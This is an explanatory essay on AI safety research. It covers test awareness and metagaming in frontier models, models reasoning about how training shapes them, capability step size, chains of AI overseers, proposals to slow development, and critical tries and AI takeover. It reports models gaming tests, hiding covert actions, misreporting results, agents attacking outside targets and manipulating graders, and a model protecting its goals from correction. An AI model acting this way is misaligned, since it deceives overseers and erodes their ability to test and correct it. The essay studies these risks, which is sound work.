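Anthropic also tries to measure the effect, using one AI system to inspect a model's internal activity and another to score the findings, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of audit records, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a significant choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers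 can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

The habit can arise at different stages of training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, suggests in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it came mostly from alignment training. In a version of OpenAI's o3, it came from training for ability, with no alignment tasks included. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, reports that during this training the share of alignment tests that the model recognised as such in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

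Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term *metagaming* for any reasoning that steps outside the task's scenario to consider graders or oversight. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released the model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

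### Whether suspicion improves behaviour

The obvious worry is that a model will behave well only in tests, and early results supported it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to follow rules against deception. OpenAI reports that covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that removing these remarks from the models' reasoning increased covert actions, while adding them reduced covert actions. So some of the improvement probably came from the models suspecting they were being tested.

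Results from 2026 are less uniform. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. It behaved worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest, apparently because it treated the unethical act as the intended solution.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found something similar at OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84% of test cases, but only 5 to 24% of real ones.

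The models' success depended on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they realised it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Even so, developers can't simply assume that models behave worse in real cases than in tests and add a safety margin.

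Measurements that manipulate a model's internal activity are also hard to interpret. Anthropic had suppressed the patterns linked to evaluation awareness to see whether its models would misbehave. AISI researchers repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that manipulating unrelated patterns, such as those for where a book was placed, changed the rate of blackmail just as much. A change in behaviour after such an intervention may therefore have nothing to do with awareness of the test.

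### Awareness or paranoia

Some people who build these tests doubt that evaluation awareness is common. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026) draws on six months spent designing tests that tempt models to cheat. Models fell for very obvious traps, such as an answer key left in the working folder. Making the tests more realistic did not increase cheating, and adding clear signs of a test did not reduce it. When asked afterwards, models often said the task might have been an alignment test, but they said the same about ordinary programming benchmarks.

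The last observation weakens any figure like AISI's 80%, because a high detection rate means little unless false alarms are rare. The author thinks that most models can't tell alignment tests from other tasks, and that Fable 5.2 has "evaluation paranoia", a false belief that it is nearly always in an alignment test. The author speculates that this happens because Anthropic's training contains many traps, some of them badly made, so a model that always suspects a trap would score best. If so, a more intelligent successor might realize that most tasks are not alignment tests and stop behaving well.

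An experiment published a day earlier, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), counts against a strong version of this view. peralice added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 already believed it was always in such a test, the line should have made little difference. But peralice tried only one task, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint about which behaviour was wanted.

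The same model cheated about 10% of the time on a broader set of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of the remaining cases it misreported the numbers its own code used, so convincingly that peralice at first blamed the grader. It also exploited a flawed task in an ordinary benchmark. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 is better mainly at avoiding recognisable traps.

Hsu and Arnesen's figures are better evidence of how common test awareness is, because they include false alarms. OpenAI's models mentioned tests far more often in tests than in real sessions, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a much lower rate still in random real use, confirming metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's responses. These figures cover only what models write down. Anthropic thinks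 its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

A hostile model could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it was sure that its actions had real effects. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) therefore suggests making real use look more like a test, so that such a model could never be sure. This might deter a strategic model, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it could make other models behave worse.

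### Models that reason about their own training

Unlike bacteria, which can't anticipate the next antibiotic, a model may be able to anticipate its next round of training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by Apollo Research in October 2026, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

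Training can correct a fault only if the model's answers reveal it. A model that chooses its answers to preserve its current goals protects those goals from correction, including any that its developers gave it by mistake. Brazilek and Ornament think such reasoning is probably widespread among capable models but sometimes hidden. They don't measure how common it is, and GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only some of the time.

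### What would show that a model is not an adversary

Low cheating rates on familiar tests are weak evidence that a model is not an adversary, since an adversary would produce them too. The direction of the model's mistakes is better evidence. A careless clerk's errors will sometimes favour the firm and sometimes the customer, so if they always favour the clerk, carelessness is a poor explanation. Similarly, if a model is not an adversary, its errors should lower its score about as often as they raise it, and should be no more frequent where the grader can't see them. Reward hacking fails this standard because by definition it raises the score, so training has already made current models adversaries in the sense that bacteria are.

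To rule out a strategic adversary, researchers would need to show that the model behaves the same when it believes it is in a test, when it believes it is not, and in comparable real work. They would also need to compare any manipulation of the model's internals with unrelated manipulations, as AISI did with GLM-5. Fable 5.1 came close to passing the simplest such check, because it cheated almost as much after being told about the benchmark. That behaviour is bad, but it is in the open and developers can work on it. Fable 5.2 cheated less and failed the check.

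The results of repairs are also evidence. If developers train away one form of cheating and other forms increase, the model is adapting to the repair. A decline in forms they did not train against, as may have happened between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, suggests that it is not. Researchers would have to repeat all these checks for each new model, because OpenAI finds that a new model may recognize a test as artificial even if the previous generation did not.

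## Growth in small steps

Repeating every check on every new model is easier if each model differs only slightly from the last. When a design grows by a tenth, most of what engineers know about it still holds, and they know where to look first for a new fault, as with the boilers.

### Bridges that outgrew their designs

In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker studied four famous bridge collapses: the Dee in Chester (1847), the Tay in Scotland (1879), the Quebec in Canada (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows in the United States (1940). They concluded that engineers had taken a design that worked and made it longer, lighter or more slender, until an effect that earlier designers could safely ignore became the main danger.

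At Chester, Robert Stephenson used cast-iron girders braced with wrought-iron bars, which railways had already used for shorter spans. His were nearly 30 metres long, and Sibly and Walker thought they twisted sideways, which shorter, stockier girders had not done. At Quebec, the designers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without recalculating the bridge's weight. The bridge collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers. Tacoma Narrows was narrower and shallower for its length than any large suspension bridge before it, and a wind of about 42 miles an hour twisted the deck until it tore apart.

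A simple column shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Suppose a column has to carry 50 tonnes. It crushes under 100 tonnes whatever its length, and it buckles, or bends sideways and collapses, under 400 tonnes. The buckling load falls with the square of the length. At one and a half times the original length it is 178 tonnes, so the column still crushes first and seems exactly as strong as before. At twice the length the two limits are equal, and at three times the length the column buckles under 44 tonnes. (In real columns the two effects overlap, so the change is less abrupt.)

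If an engineer jumped from one and a half times the original length to three times, the bridge would collapse. An engineer who increased the length gradually, loading a sample until it failed at each step, would notice the strength falling just past double the original length and would see the sample bend. Small steps are not enough without such tests, because an engineer who never tested a column beyond 50 tonnes would get no warning until one buckled, at a little under three times the original length.

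Large steps sometimes succeed. The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet, nearly double the previous record, and is still in use. Its engineers had a good theory of how a suspended deck bends under traffic. The theory left out motion caused by wind, but the deck was so heavy that wind hardly moved it. The bridge's success encouraged other engineers to build lighter decks, which wind could move much more, and the one at Tacoma collapsed in 1940.

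The four collapses came about thirty years apart, and in 1970 two steel box-girder bridges, in Wales and Australia, fell during construction. Sibly and Walker suspected that each generation of engineers forgot the assumptions behind the designs it inherited. Five dates chosen from famous failures can't establish a cycle, and the comparison leaves out designs that engineers extended safely. The hidden change in how a structure fails is much better established, because engineers can calculate it.

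### A new use is also a step

A new use can expose a new fault in a design even if the design hasn't grown. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and steam engines remained stationary for the next seventy years. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle, reportedly without brakes, and according to a possibly untrue story, he drove it into a wall. Experience with pumps could not have revealed this fault, because pumps don't need brakes.

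In 2026, an opponent of current AI development used this case to argue that people might fail at alignment even if it were only as hard as the steam engine. In the opponent's example, a builder with full knowledge of pumps has to make a steam vehicle in 1765, and any serious mistake will kill the builder. The builder might solve every problem pumps have ever had and still not think of brakes. Similarly, developers might align an AI system almost powerful enough to kill everyone, then find that the next one needs a small repair they have no chance to make.

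A builder might still have foreseen the need for brakes by thinking of the machine as a wagon, since wagon drivers already had ways to slow a heavy load on a hill. But the builder would have had to pick the right comparison in advance.

AI developers take steps of this kind when they give a model new powers or have many copies work together. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an episode involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. A group of AI agents reportedly went beyond their tasks, launched cyber activities against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them. They did little tangible damage. Tests of a single agent would not have shown how agents behave as a group.

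### Measuring the step

*Step size* is how much a system's capability grows between one chance to find and fix faults and the next. If capability doubles every D months and people need T months to find and fix a fault, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in that time.

METR estimated in March 2025 that models' time horizon, its measure of how long a task they can complete, had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

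| Time to find and fix a fault | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |

If the doubling time halves, the factor by which the time horizon grows during a repair is squared, so the effect is greatest for slow repairs. In 2025, Anthropic took about four months to get from models that blackmailed people in its tests to one that hardly ever did. At the latest pace, the time horizon would slightly more than double in that time. To keep it from growing to one and a half times its length during a repair, developers would have to find and fix each fault within about two months.

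The formula is limited by how well we measure ability. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as capable, or ten times as hard to oversee. Going from one minute to two may matter very little, while going from 16 hours to 32 may allow a model to finish a whole project unsupervised. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. Witkin notes that the lengths are much shorter at an 80% success rate, although they grow at a similar speed.

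Growth may be slower in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI reports that its agents still improved, with success on tasks of four to eight hours rising from 13% in March to 35% in October.

The trend on METR's own tasks has lasted longer than some expected. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still growth of about tenfold a year.

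### Whether progress has been smooth

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One was that AI's abilities would probably grow very fast at some point, and many safeguards could then fail at once. Paul Christiano agreed with about half the list but expected more gradual progress, with people and AI systems working closely together.

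A reader who reviewed the list in spring 2026 judged that the previous four years had fit Christiano's view better. Models had improved gradually even though developers were already using them heavily in AI research. If this continues, alignment methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, rather than all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4.

Others objected that Yudkowsky was writing about much more powerful systems, so a few smooth years don't contradict him. That is fair, but it makes his warning hard to test. A more serious objection is that danger may not grow in proportion to ability. Suppose a model can defeat its monitors only if it scores above 100 on some test, and each release scores 5 points more than the last. The models at 90, 95 and 100 all seem equally safe, but the model at 105 defeats them, although the step was no larger than before.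 The column's weakness likewise didn't show until it was twice as long. Developers can look for such a threshold by asking a model to try to evade the monitors and measuring how close it comes, although a model that hid its ability would make the measurement unreliable.

Recent data on training are relevant to both sides of the dispute. Developers judge the first stage of training by its *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each small piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that piece coming next. Researchers call the average over a large sample *log-perplexity*. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

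In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

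Abilities appeared suddenly, without a sudden drop in the loss. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it started producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Nobody had known beforehand at what log-perplexity this would happen. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, hardly longer than Anthropic needed to stop the blackmail.

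In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small sample. Critics also point out that recent models train on more code, so they might improve at predicting code without improving as much elsewhere. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models with publicly downloadable weights and found that the choice between code and other text made little difference to the results.

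Loss also doesn't measure the capabilities developers add with reinforcement learning after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

### AI that speeds up AI research

The step could grow further if AI systems help to build their successors. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI help with the research.

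Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that including unreleased internal models rules this out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

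Faster research does not necessarily enlarge the step. If AI halved both the doubling time and the time needed for repairs, T/D would stay the same. Pachocki expects AI to help considerably with alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to keep up with what it could do for training. Some researchers are more hopeful because many safety experiments need little computing power, so AI agents can try more ideas for the same money. OpenAI reports that its documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. This large increase in effort doesn't show whether anyone is fixing faults faster.

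### Using each model to oversee the next

Many developers hope to oversee increasingly capable AI by having a trusted model check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted model and checks the next one. The first model is then the only one that people have to oversee without AI help.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues estimated how well such a chain might work. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries not to be fooled. They rated the models on the Elo scale used for chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. For a final model 400 points ahead of the original overseer in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a search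 for a fault deliberately hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The estimates were lower for stronger models.

Splitting the gap into more steps helps only up to a point. Suppose the rules favour the overseer by 800 points, so an overseer 400 points weaker still wins 10 times in 11. Suppose also that the checks are independent and one failure ruins the chain.

| Steps used to cover 400 points | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
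|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 91% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 93% |
| 8 | 98.7% | 90% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 80% |

A smaller gap between the overseer and the model it checks makes each check easier. But an overseer still misses about one fault in a hundred when the other model is its equal, and these misses add up over a long chain. If the rules gave the overseer no advantage, it would lose to an equal half the time, and extra steps would make things worse. So a chain of small steps also needs a method of checking that strongly favours the overseer.

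The assumption that one failure ruins everything is too pessimistic for today's models, because developers often find and repair faults after release. That assumption would be realistic for a critical try, where nobody could repair the damage. The assumption of independence is too optimistic, because a model that checks its successor may share the successor's blind spots.

Experiments on training give a somewhat better picture. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers over the weaker model's, it typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It therefore did more than copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it fell well short of its full ability. Training in stages, through models of intermediate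 size, helped with chess puzzles but only slightly or not at all with other tasks. These models had no reason to deceive their supervisors, which makes the experiment easier than the case people fear.

Detection also depends on how strong the monitor is relative to the agent it watches, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks monitors that grow along with the models can help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a sealed test environment. He also acknowledges that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In Anthropic's latest models, the automated score for misaligned behaviour falls with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Kaplan warns that the models' growing awareness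 of tests complicates this.

Evan Hubinger cautions that the steps so far may have been the easy ones, and that the hard part may begin only when people can no longer follow a model's work. He also worries that training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, could reward a model for seeking power.

People could reach the hard part of overseeing AI by a small step. Each model might be only slightly harder to follow than the last, until overseers were accepting a model's work because an earlier model had approved it. Researchers can watch for this by testing the chain of models on problems whose answers they know. If the success rate falls gradually, they will have some warning. But they would have to assume that models behave the same way on problems without known answers.

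### Attempts to slow the growth

If developers can't make repairs faster, they can make each step smaller by slowing growth. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had become convinced that investment in safety could not keep up without a slower pace. One of his ideas, according to NDTV Profit, is a series of checkpoints. Once a model reached a set level of ability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before making it more capable or releasing it.

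*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this in November with proposals for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic is starting with 14 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. A wait could hold back that much growth only if all progress stopped, but researchers and older models keep working. The 14-day rule usefully lets Anthropic use the new model for alignment and security work, so repairs can get ahead of new abilities. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work. No one outside the company saw the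 original date for the delayed training either, so outsiders have to take the delay on trust.

The delay will probably have very little effect on its own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At the current pace, the time horizon grows by less than 2% in that time. Other companies have not stopped, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments.

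OpenAI proposes a limit on loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would apply no matter how much of the research AI had automated.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Developers could use reinforcement learning to raise a model's abilities without changing its loss. IT之家 gives a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137 for GPT-4.5, compared with 0.902 and 149 for o3. A limit between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A loss limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which is where reward hacking comes from. Kaplan would rather combine several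 measures, including tests of finished models, auditors inside companies and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much a loss limit would slow progress. Among 19 open-weight models, the capability score at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the leading open-weight models overall. On these figures, capping the loss would slow progress to about 52% of its previous rate (range 35 to 75%). If the growth of time horizons slowed by the same proportion, they would grow by a factor of about 1.8 during a six-month repair, instead of 3.2. This is a worthwhile reduction, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies, which would have a strong reason to find other ways to improve their models.

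A wait can even make the next step larger. According to Lorica, Kaplan's reply to OpenAI raises the possibility that companies would spend the wait finding better ways to train. If they then used all the improvements at once, the new model could differ more from the last than it would have without the wait. Checkpoints based on ability avoid this problem if developers can measure ability during training and stop when the model reaches a checkpoint.

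How much developers need to slow down depends on how long the repairs take. If aligning the next generation of systems took three years, they would have to slow progress to a tenth of its November 2026 pace to keep growth to a single doubling in that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

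## Failures that can be survived and repaired

More time for repairs helps only if someone can still make them after a failure. An *irretrievable failure* is one after which nobody can repair the system or try again, and a *critical try* is an attempt whose failure would be irretrievable.

Whether a try is critical, meaning that failure can't be undone, depends on who is making it. A shoe company can sell a bad shoe and correct the design, but if it runs out of money, its founders lose the company for good, while everyone else can go on making shoes. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) to argue that having many chances to correct small mistakes does not give you a second chance at the whole project. He thinks building superintelligence is a critical try for all of humanity, and he supports this with the examples of two lost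 spacecraft and a lost war.

### A repair that destroyed the means of repair

NASA's Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in July 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. By 1982 its battery was wearing out, and on 11 November controllers sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander had outlasted its orbiter and was transmitting directly to Earth, according to *Viking 1 shuts down*, so once the antenna pointed the wrong way it could not receive a correction. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent commands for several months before giving up, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*.

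Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link reduced the problem of the lander's distance but did not remove it. Any fault in the link itself left the engineers no better off than if they had no link. He compares this to an aircraft, which still has its full weight while its wings hold it up.

The link was still worth having. Viking 1 had finished its main mission in 1976, so NASA lost only extra years of data through the mistake. One reader of the essay points out that waiting was also risky, because a complete drain would have ruined the battery. The weakness was that a repair could damage the lander's only means of repair. The crew of Apollo 13 had a separate system to fall back on. When an oxygen tank exploded on their way to the Moon in 1970 and crippled the main spacecraft, they used the oxygen, power and engine of their landing craft to get home.

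Developers repair an AI system by retraining it or shutting it down. A bad training run could produce a model that resists both, and its developer, like the Viking controllers, would then have lost the means of fixing the mistake.

### A probe lost despite known physics

Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for eleven months before NASA lost contact with it in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) found no conclusive evidence of the cause. Controllers had switched off the transmitter for a few minutes to protect it while the probe pressurised its fuel tanks, and they never heard from it again. The investigators therefore had no data from the moment of failure. They worked through about 60 possible causes and judged one the most probable. Oxidiser had seeped through valves during the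 long flight and mixed with fuel in the pipes. (Yudkowsky says that the explosion came when the engine restarted, but NASA lost contact nearly three days before the engine was due to fire.)

Engineers originally planned to pressurise Mars Observer's tanks five days after launch. FYI's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), from a science policy news service, explains that early pressurisation had caused trouble on other spacecraft, so managers decided to wait until the probe was near Mars. The valves then had to hold for eleven months instead of five days, in much colder conditions. The managers had learned from earlier failures, but their change probably exposed the probe to a new one.

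Yudkowsky writes that NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown other probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and had years to prepare. He says these advantages helped the Mars Observer probe almost succeed, but NASA was still flying that mission for the first time.

The investigators criticized NASA for relying too heavily on equipment and procedures from Earth satellites, whose missions were fundamentally different. Engineers had modified some systems so much that their past record was no longer evidence of reliability, and they should have retested others for a three-year interplanetary mission. Some of the danger therefore came from ordinary carelessness, which makes the case weaker evidence that even very careful engineers fail. The mistake is still relevant to AI, because developers also rely on methods that worked on earlier models.

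NASA as a whole survived the loss. In 1996 it launched another probe, Mars Global Surveyor, with copies of several of the lost instruments.

### An invasion that outran the response

Yudkowsky uses the fall of France to argue that gradual AI progress may not give people enough time to react to trouble as it appears, as some hope it will. From 1929 the French built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts meant to hold off a surprise German attack until the French army could move into position. French planners thought an attacking force would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 German tanks reached the river beyond the forest on the third day and crossed it on the fourth. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began. Although the Germans had crossed the border gradually,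 one battalion after another, the French could not correct their plan in time.

Another reader, drawing on the historian Bret Devereaux and the AskHistorians forum, says that this misrepresents the purpose of the forts. The French wanted to avoid another four years of trench warfare. The Line was supposed to push the Germans towards Belgium, where the French field army would meet them in one decisive battle. The forts succeeded in this, but the army lost the battle. The French also underestimated what Germany wanted, since they did not expect a long occupation of Paris. Even so, the French suffered less than half as many casualties as in the First World War.

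The French plan as a whole still failed, so the reader is right that these corrections don't undermine the argument. Yudkowsky replies that French war games had revealed the danger in the Ardennes and that the high command dismissed it. If so, the French had useful feedback years before the invasion and ignored it, so speed was only part of their problem.

Another objection is that both sides in a war get only one try. Germany's plan was also a gamble it could not repeat, and it worked. Having only one try can even help the weaker side, since a player with a 30% chance of winning any single game has only about a 16% chance of winning a best-of-five match. So we can't infer how likely people are to fail from their having only one try.

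An AI system that tried to take control might also get only one try, if people noticed and shut it down. But if they didn't notice, or blamed the incident on poor computer security, the system or its successors could try again, while people could not try again after losing control.

One commenter compares all three cases to steering, where the driver has to correct course faster than the vehicle drifts. The Viking controllers lost the ability to steer. The Mars Observer team could have steered but had no instrument to show them the drift. The French misjudged both how fast the Germans would move and how fast they themselves could respond.

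### What Yudkowsky claims

Yudkowsky argues that any theory of how to survive AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AI too weak to do so, and then has to carry over to the stronger system untested. This claim underlies the gap between "before" and "after" in his book with Soares. Critics have often taken him to mean that people can learn nothing about alignment before the critical try. He denies this, and in his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism he had already written that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems.

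He argues that a weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't overpower people, so it has a motive to behave well whatever it wants. A system strong enough to overpower them would lose that motive, which is his reason for expecting trouble at that point. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten dollars.

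Yudkowsky adds that the claim doesn't require AI to improve overnight or every mistake to be fatal. He also doesn't think people could make AI safe through theory alone.

In this form the claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is. For that, Yudkowsky relies on a comparison with Mars Observer. He thinks AI will change far more between safe experiments and real superintelligence than the probe's conditions changed between the test chamber and space, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe. He thinks a competent engineer would refuse the project.

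### Learning before the critical try

Christiano had replied to the earlier list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but objected that Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that researchers can't learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can already study small versions of alignment failures and set standards they can't yet meet for understanding a model's internals.

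Yudkowsky argued that a deceptive model would hide other problems until it was too late to study them. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception itself in advance. Solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them, and those problems would hardly matter if deception remained unsolved.

Christiano was more worried about whether companies would be motivated to solve alignment. A boilermaker whose boilers burst soon loses customers, but a company can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, and nothing then forces it to solve the problem before the critical try. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

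People have sometimes succeeded on a critical try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He explains that people usually do this by first working in less dangerous situations that are similar enough to learn from.

Apollo fits this description well. Robot probes began landing on the Moon in 1966. Apollo 8 carried people around it in December 1968, and the crew of Apollo 9 flew the landing craft in Earth orbit in March 1969. Two months later, Apollo 10 took the landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. When Apollo 11 landed in July, only the final descent and the return from the surface were new. The crew could also have abandoned the landing during most of the descent.

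However, a landing craft obeys the same physics in Earth orbit as near the Moon, and its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the flight is a rehearsal. An AI model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, so a successful rehearsal is weaker evidence for AI.

Carlsmith also points out that almost any action is a critical try relative to some assumption. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes it isn't poisoned, and won't get a second chance if it is. Nobody worries about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. So a try is critical if failure would rule out another attempt, however unlikely failure is.

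With AI, the probability could turn out to be low even if developers aren't especially skilful, perhaps because ordinary training doesn't produce models that scheme for power. Carlsmith does not assume this, and he says that going ahead with a significant chance of disaster would be extremely frightening even if the danger later proved unreal. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he wrote that the problem still needs significant scientific progress, which he hopes AI systems will speed up.

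### When AI could take control

Carlsmith tries to say more exactly when a critical try would occur. He uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Until AI systems have this advantage, people are safe from a takeover even if the systems attempt one, but after that their safety depends on the systems choosing not to. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

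| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one system |
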